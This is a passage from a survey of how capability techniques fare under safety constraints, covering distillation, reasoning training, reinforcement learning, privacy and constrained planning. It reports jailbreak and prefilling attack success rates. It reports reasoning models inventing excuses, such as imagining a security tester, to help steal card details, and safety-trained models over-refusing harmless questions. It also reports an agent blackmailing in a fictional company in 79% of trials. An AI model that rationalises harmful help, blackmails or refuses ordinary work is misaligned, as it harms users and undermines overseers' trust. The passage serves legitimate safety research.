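On average, OPSA scored 3.0 points higher than ThinkSafe in reasoning. More than half of this difference came from one programming test, where OPSA led by 8.7 points, while its lead in school mathematics was only 0.9. Qwen3-1.7B also refused more harmless prompts with OPSA, rejecting 20.8% of one set compared with 7.6% with ThinkSafe.

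OPSA helped most against attackers who write the opening tokens themselves, as expected if refusals depend on those tokens. For R1-Distill-1.5B, this attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. For two Qwen3 models, the success rate fell to zero with OPSA. But against an attacker model that keeps revising its request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

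A model can also resist most jailbreak attempts and still be vulnerable on many harmful behaviours. After OPSA, jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts against Qwen3-8B, but at least one of those prompts worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful behaviours tested.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that self-distillation can also make a model much less helpful. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text, using a teacher that was given a written set of safety principles. On one test, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 64.5% of the time for safety but only 25.0% of the time for helpfulness, where 50% would mean the two models were even. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described and criticised the methods, while the trained model refused to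 answer.

Wen and colleagues trace this to the teacher, which wrote short, cautious answers when given the principles. Their version of D made the problem worse because it heavily penalises any token to which the teacher assigns a low probability, which pushes the student towards the few phrases the teacher is most likely to produce. A variant that preserved variety kept helpfulness at 45.9% but hardly improved safety, at 50.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning did well on this test, with 63.8% for safety and 50.7% for helpfulness, but on another benchmark it reduced the rate of complying with safe requests from 95.0% to 51.8%.

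To fix this, they train the teacher on a mixture of cautious and expressive answers before distilling it. They report better safety and helpfulness, and a smaller loss of reasoning, than with the methods they compared it to. Fu and colleagues guarded against the same problem with a separate instruction for harmless prompts and a less one-sided D.

Other researchers have tried to protect reasoning more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also describes a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability.

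### Reasoning training that undoes refusals

Developers can also do the reverse and teach reasoning to a model that already refuses harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested public reasoning models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights on 313 harmful requests. The models' attack success rates rose from below 5% before training on mathematics, science or code to between 60% and 95% afterwards. One of these models, s1.1, had learned to reason from 1,000 examples, none of them about harmful requests.

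The models often invented excuses for answering harmful requests. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one noted that this is a serious crime, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and went on to help. Such excuses appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so other causes must account for the rest.

The models could still recognise harmful requests, so this isn't ordinary forgetting. In more than 85% of these cases they identified the request as harmful in their reasoning, and when asked directly whether a request was safe, models were right 95% to 99% of the time. Yong and Bach also measured s1.1's internal activity and found that reasoning training had made it more inclined to comply from the outset. Each excuse increased that inclination and weakened the model's internal signal that the request was harmful. When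 they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither measure changed much. Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse made the model refuse again.

This kind of failure happens in the middle of the reasoning, so the first few tokens alone don't fully explain it. The failure also helps explain why reasoning models become much safer when made to answer without thinking, an earlier finding that Yong and Bach cite.

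The remedy was to add a small amount of safety data to the capability training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from its original starting point, mixing 50 examples of safe reasoning into the 1,000 ordinary ones. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

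A model trained to reason can still refuse harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family. It also warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that the damage to safety depends on how a model learns to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written solutions, while in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, it writes its own and is rewarded when a program confirms the answer is right. On average across five sets of harmful requests, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 24.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2.

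That average makes reinforcement learning look safer than the individual results do. On the largest set, of 1,000 requests, four of the six models trained this way became slightly more harmful. The average fell because the other two were trained from a mathematics model that already answered 62.6% of the requests harmfully, and so had few refusals to lose.

The fairest comparison involves four versions of one model that had already received safety training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The last two columns are mathematics tests:

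| Further training | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Supervised (s1.1) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning did the least damage, but it also improved the model very little. OpenThinker and s1.1 gained 40 points or more on the harder test, while the reinforcement-learning model gained about three. It may have kept most of its refusals because it had hardly changed.

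Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for safety to survive. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the best balance between reward and penalty, each way of answering becomes more or less common according to how often it succeeds:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(success rate/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. This reweighting changes average safety unless safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often. Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, one safe 70% of the time and the other 90%, so average safety is 80%. If the less safe style succeeds more often and gets three times the weight of the other, average safety falls to (3 × 70% + 90%)/4 = 75%.

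The theorem assumes that success and safety are independent in this way, and an excuse-making model that has learned to press on with every problem would violate that assumption. The penalty also gives little protection. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the larger model, and at that strength the formula could let a style that always succeeds outweigh one that always fails by a factor of e^1000. Real training stops long before that point, so short training probably explains the small changes in safety better than the theorem does.

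Both studies found that supervised fine-tuning left s1.1-32B much less safe than the model it came from. They disagree about reinforcement learning, because two of the models Yong and Bach found unsafe were, by their description, trained with reinforcement learning alone. Those were finished public models, one of them trained on 47,000 mathematics problems, whereas Cho and colleagues stopped their own runs early. The studies also scored answers differently. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or more on a five-point scale, while Cho and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier that ignores vague or minor cases. Neither team trained the same model to the same level of reasoning with both methods, which would settle whether the method itself protects refusals.

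## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the techniques break in at least some settings, but a few carry over intact or even help more under the constraint:

| Technique | Constraint | Effect without the constraint | Effect with it | Repair | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Resistance to altered images | Raises accuracy | CutMix does slightly worse than padding and cropping | Weight averaging | About 2.6 points of clean accuracy in the smallest network |
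| Warm start, image classifiers | Resistance to altered images | Raises accuracy and saves training | Ngnawé and colleagues get clean accuracy of only 3% to 8% on aircraft | Gradual increase in perturbation size | Some robust accuracy in nine of 30 combinations |
| Warm start, reinforcement learning | Average cost limit | Saves trial and error | Chen and colleagues see it lose to training from scratch on some tasks and win on others | Corrected value estimates and a faster multiplier | Temporary violations of the limit |
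| Distillation, image classifiers | Resistance to altered images | Makes small networks more accurate | Lee and Chung's most robust teacher produces a worse student than training without a teacher | A less confident teacher, or reweighted examples | About two points if the developer must keep the confident teacher |
| Distillation, language models | Refusal of harmful requests | Transfers skills cheaply | Some students give more unsafe answers | Plain refusals, or a copy of the student as teacher | Some mathematical ability with plain refusals |
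| Scaling, image classifiers | Resistance to altered images | Brings steady gains | Gains are slow, with a predicted ceiling of about 90% | Better balance between network size and number of images | Robust accuracy is still below 75% |
| Scaling, language models | Privacy guarantee | Brings steady gains | Extra compute almost stops helping | Smaller models, huge batches, data from more people | Several years of progress in ability |
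| Warm start from public data | Privacy guarantee | Raises accuracy | Raises accuracy far more | None | No guarantee for the public data |
| Drawing more answers | Learned safety filter | Raises quality, up to a point | Unsafe answers rise with one reward model and fall with another | A cap on the preference for high scores | Part of the benefit of a good reward model |
| Reasoning training | Refusal of harmful requests | Raises mathematics scores | Models answer most harmful requests | 50 safe examples among 1,000 | Little on the tests used |
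| Longer reasoning at run time | Resistance to inserted commands | Improves answers | Fewer attacks succeed | None | Safety of the reasoning itself, if attackers can read it |
| Learning from demonstrations | Joint limits on a robot arm | Teaches the task | Half of all steps or fewer stay within the tightest limits | Exact correction of each movement | Little or no task success |

### Testing the causes

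Four explanations recur in these cases, and each makes a prediction that the experiments can test.

One reason techniques break is that the constraint moves the best solution, so settings from ordinary training are wrong. New settings should then restore most of the benefit, as they did for augmentation and for the clean accuracy of warm-started image classifiers. Private training is different. Even with settings chosen for it, VaultGemma performs only at about the level of GPT-2, because the best solution available under the constraint is much worse, however the settings are tuned.

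Sparse or approximate safety signals explain fewer cases. If the signal is at fault, a better one should solve the problem. This was true in Wachi and colleagues' simulation, where unsafe choices disappeared once they removed the filter's mistakes. It was only partly true for Chen and colleagues, who blame the rarity of costs in their recorded data but gained more from correcting the reward estimates. Adversarial training doesn't fit this explanation, because the attack generates a new worst-case version of every picture in every epoch.

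If the constraint uses up data or model capacity, more of either should help. Extra images and larger networks helped robust classifiers, and data from more people helped private training. But larger student models also became less safe after copying o1-mini's replies, so a lack of capacity can't be the main cause in that case.

Overwriting best explains why some language models stop refusing after further training. If so, including a few safety examples in the later training should preserve the refusals, as it did for Yong and Bach. Overwriting also happens in the other direction in robust fine-tuning, where the safety training distorts features that the capability training produced.

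Some cases have several causes. A confident teacher harms a robust student partly because the student has too little capacity and partly because a strict constraint changes which teacher is best. In the case of o1-mini's replies, unsuitable training data and overwriting probably both contributed.

The loan example from Woodworth and colleagues fits none of the four. In that example, the finished classifier has discarded information that a fair decision needs. This failure is especially serious for a developer who adds safety last, because the only remedy is to go back to an earlier stage.

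The techniques that still worked under a safety constraint were mostly unaffected by these causes. Pretraining on public data uses none of the privacy budget, longer reasoning doesn't change the model's weights, and fairness thresholds change the decisions but not the underlying scores.

### Why a cost limit complicates planning

For decision problems with cost limits, mathematics explains part of the pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on a principle named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

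V(s) = maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + average of V(next state) ]

V(s) is the best total reward a program can expect from state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state. The equation lets the program improve its policy one state at a time, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the program got there. A single policy is then best from every starting state, and it never needs to randomise.

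A cost limit can remove both advantages. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* show this with two states, left and right. On the right, each step earns 1 point of reward and 1 point of safety. On the left, staying earns nothing, while moving right earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 point of safety. Suppose that only one step counts and that the average safety score must not fall below zero. The best policy then depends on where the runs start:

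| Runs that start on the left | Best chance of moving right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Runs that start on the right accumulate safety points, which offset risky moves from the left. The best action in the left state therefore differs between rows, even though the state itself is the same. In the middle row, the policy also has to randomise, as in the example of actions A and B.

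*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a policy with K cost limits never has to randomise in more than K states. The proof covers long-run averages in problems where every deterministic policy ends up circulating within one group of states.

Forbidding randomisation can make the problem much harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof starts from the old puzzle of whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start, and sets limits that a policy can meet only by following such a route.

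The best action can also depend on what might have happened earlier. In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv (1996) showed that a problem with limits on average behaviour may have only one best policy, and that this policy may violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The program may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over all runs. Half of the runs enter a region where 20% of the time is bad, whatever the policy does. The other half reach a choice between action b, which earns $20 a step with 10% bad time, and action a, which earns $10 a step with at most 5% bad time.

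A program that starts at the choice should take b, because 10% is within the limit. A program that starts earlier must plan to take a, because with b the average would be:

½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%

The program must give up half its income at the choice because of a region it can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues show that a modified form of Bellman's principle holds if the limit changes along the way. The unlucky runs use up most of the allowance, which leaves a limit of 5% for the runs that reach the choice.

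Such an adjusted limit can also become far too loose, because a limit on an average allows almost anything in a sufficiently rare situation. They illustrate this with a lottery. Suppose the limit allows people to be broke 30% of the time on average, and those who don't win are broke 20% of the time. If one person in a thousand wins, the winners could squander everything and be broke all the time, and the average would rise only to 20.08%.

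Haviv preferred a limit that every run must meet, but no policy can meet it in his own example because half of the runs exceed 12.5% regardless. Chong and colleagues would apply limits only to what the policy's decisions can affect, which makes b the right choice from either starting point.

A stricter alternative requires the running total of costs to stay within a budget at all times. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a policy must then track the cost so far but no longer needs to randomise. Finding even a useful approximation to the best policy is NP-hard in general, but efficient methods exist if the policy may go slightly over the budget and no single cost is too large.

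These results show why a policy or value estimate that is right for one limit or starting point can be wrong for another. They don't explain the failed warm starts of Chen and colleagues, where the measured errors in the value estimates were more ordinary. They also don't apply directly to image classifiers, which don't plan a sequence of actions.

### Safe on average

The lottery problem has a counterpart in language models. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study how fine-tuning on a new task affects a model's safe answers. For each prompt, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give a recorded safe answer, using the logarithm of the probability. Suppose that the average loss may not exceed μ and that any loss above τ is unacceptable. They prove that the share of prompts with an unacceptable loss can be anything below:

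μ/τ

With μ at 0.1 and τ at 1, for example, 9% of prompts could lose 1.1 each while the rest lose nothing. The average loss would be 0.099, so the model would comply. The share of prompts with losses this large could be higher if improvements on other prompts can offset them, as they can in a plain average.

The proof shows what an average limit permits, not how often the problem occurs. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, provide measurements. They fine-tuned small language models for three tasks: refusing harmful requests, deciding when to use a software tool, and ranking search results. They compared a fixed penalty, a limit on the average and a separate limit for each training example, which needs a separate multiplier for each. The table gives the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples, on a different scale for each task:

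| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Using tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

In the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a heavier fixed penalty reduced the large violations. The models met the requirement by a wide margin on easy examples and still failed badly on hard ones.

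Limits on each example did not make the models much less useful. In the safety task, the model refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With an average limit, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. Hounie and colleagues say that their method also achieved a better average objective in all three tasks. But for tool use, where a lower figure is better, their method's figure was 7.5 and the average limit's was 7, a difference within the variation between runs.

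Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, so the paper also tests a version that allows individual limits to be exceeded with a penalty. This version changed the original model less, but the share of harmless answers on a second safety test fell from 96% to between 60% and 77%.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. Safe RLHF trains a language model to earn reward under a limit on average harm. The new version compares the whole range of harm scores with a reference model's. Variants that give extra weight to the worst cases beat the original in head-to-head comparisons on unfamiliar prompts.

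Entesari and Fazlyab's own remedy is to limit the share of safety examples with an unacceptable loss, in their main tests to 5%. They change a training step only when it would break the limit. To test this, they fine-tuned three models on small tasks in which half of the examples were harmful. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics:

| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
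|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| With the limit | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit kept harmful answers near the starting level but removed most of the improvement in mathematics. With the limit, that model lost little or no accuracy on two simpler tasks, sorting film reviews and news stories. None of the seven other defences in the main comparison simply limited average loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of limiting the share rather than the average.

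A limit set relative to a reference model also depends on how safe that model is. Before the fine-tuning, Entesari and Fazlyab gave each model extra safety training, and two of the three became more harmful by the researchers' own measure. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful answers rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. The method then preserved a safety level worse than the original model's.

### How far to trust the evidence

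There seems to be no survey of how often capability techniques break under safety constraints, and the published cases are a biased sample. Most papers that report a break also propose a repair, which gives the researchers a reason to make the old method look bad. Ngnawé and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Lee and Chung all had this incentive. Zhang and colleagues had the opposite incentive. They hoped copying refusals would make models safer, but reported that it did not.

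Under-tuned baselines are a related problem. Liu and colleagues got better results with a fixed attack, which suggests that Ngnawé and colleagues could have tuned theirs further. Chen and colleagues did more to make their comparison fair by checking that their version of training from scratch performed about as well as one from a standard software library with the same number of interactions.

Several teams have found evidence for some of the breaks. For robust warm starts, Hua and colleagues had already reported similar failures in 2023. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, pretrained classifiers were more sensitive to attack than classifiers trained only on the target dataset. On CIFAR-10, pretraining barely improved accuracy. The experiment confirms that fragile features carry over from pretraining, but it did not use adversarial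 training, so it doesn't show that adversarial fine-tuning fails.

The repairs need just as much scrutiny. When Croce and Hein retested published defences, nearly all were weaker than originally reported. Gradually increasing the perturbation size has also had mixed results outside fine-tuning. In earlier work on training from scratch, cited by Ngnawé and colleagues, it did little for ResNets but improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers.

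Broad comparisons tend to give less dramatic results than papers that introduce a new method. Cruz and Hardt found that adding fairness after training worked as well as any other method, and Spoor and colleagues found no consistently best way to set a multiplier. In Heuillet and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary pretrained model with no special schedule performed best.

Techniques that still work well after a safety constraint is added are also less likely to get their own paper. Weight averaging improved both adversarial and private training, but papers on those methods include it as one of several techniques. Published papers therefore probably overstate how often techniques break, although nobody can say by how much.

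Most of the experiments are small. Much of the work on robust classifiers uses the small images in CIFAR-10, and the scaling law for private training comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger models could behave better or worse. The safety tax nearly disappeared for the largest Qwen3 model that Fu and colleagues tested, but Ehghaghi and colleagues found that larger size gave little protection against ready-made jailbreak prompts.

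The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one factor and the failure appeared or disappeared. Lee and Chung changed the teacher's confidence, and Wachi and colleagues changed the reward model. Such experiments establish that a mechanism is real, but not how common it is.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers in other fields have long argued against adding safety at the end. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its separate parts. Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, sensors in the landing legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the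 surface.

On this view, adding a safety feature late is expensive because early design decisions have already fixed how the parts interact. Designers who find a hazard late often have to choose between paying for a redesign and adding a protective device that leaves the hazard in place.

Several AI cases fit Leveson's argument. Safety depended on the reward model in Wachi and colleagues' experiments and on the prompt template in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, though neither part had a safety role. Hartmann and Naghizadeh's driving policy worked with explicit limits only if the limits were present during distillation.

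The comparison with physical engineering is limited because a developer can retrain the last stage of a language model for a small fraction of its total cost, while rebuilding the last stage of an aircraft is expensive. Simple clipping also kept robot arms within their joint limits without retraining. The argument is strongest where an early decision is hard to reverse, such as training on private data without a privacy guarantee or teaching a model dangerous knowledge.

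### What safety research gains from capability progress

Anthropic answered the demand that safety come first by arguing in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that safety research has to use the most advanced models, partly because some dangers may appear only in them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), writing that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Both companies sell such models, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

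Capability research has nevertheless supplied several of the fixes. Image generators, which researchers developed to make better pictures, now provide most of the training data for robust classifiers. Pretraining on public data made accurate private classifiers practical. In the driving experiments, a larger and better-trained policy reduced failures far more than the explicit limits did. Some safety methods also depend on a recent ability. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) taught OpenAI's o1 model to reason about written safety rules before answering, which requires a model that can reason at some length.

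Safety research doesn't always need the newest models. Many of the failures described here appeared in small open models that anyone can download. Weaker models are often enough to study even the dangers that people associate with advanced systems. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether AI agents would resort to blackmail in a fictional company, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, did so in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

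Safety research varies in how much it needs capable models. Researchers can prove theorems about limits on overhead without any model, and they can study much of a network's internal workings in small ones. To test whether a safeguard can contain a model that is trying to evade it, they need a model capable of a serious attempt. Faster capability progress would therefore help some safety research much more than the rest, while leaving less time for all of it.
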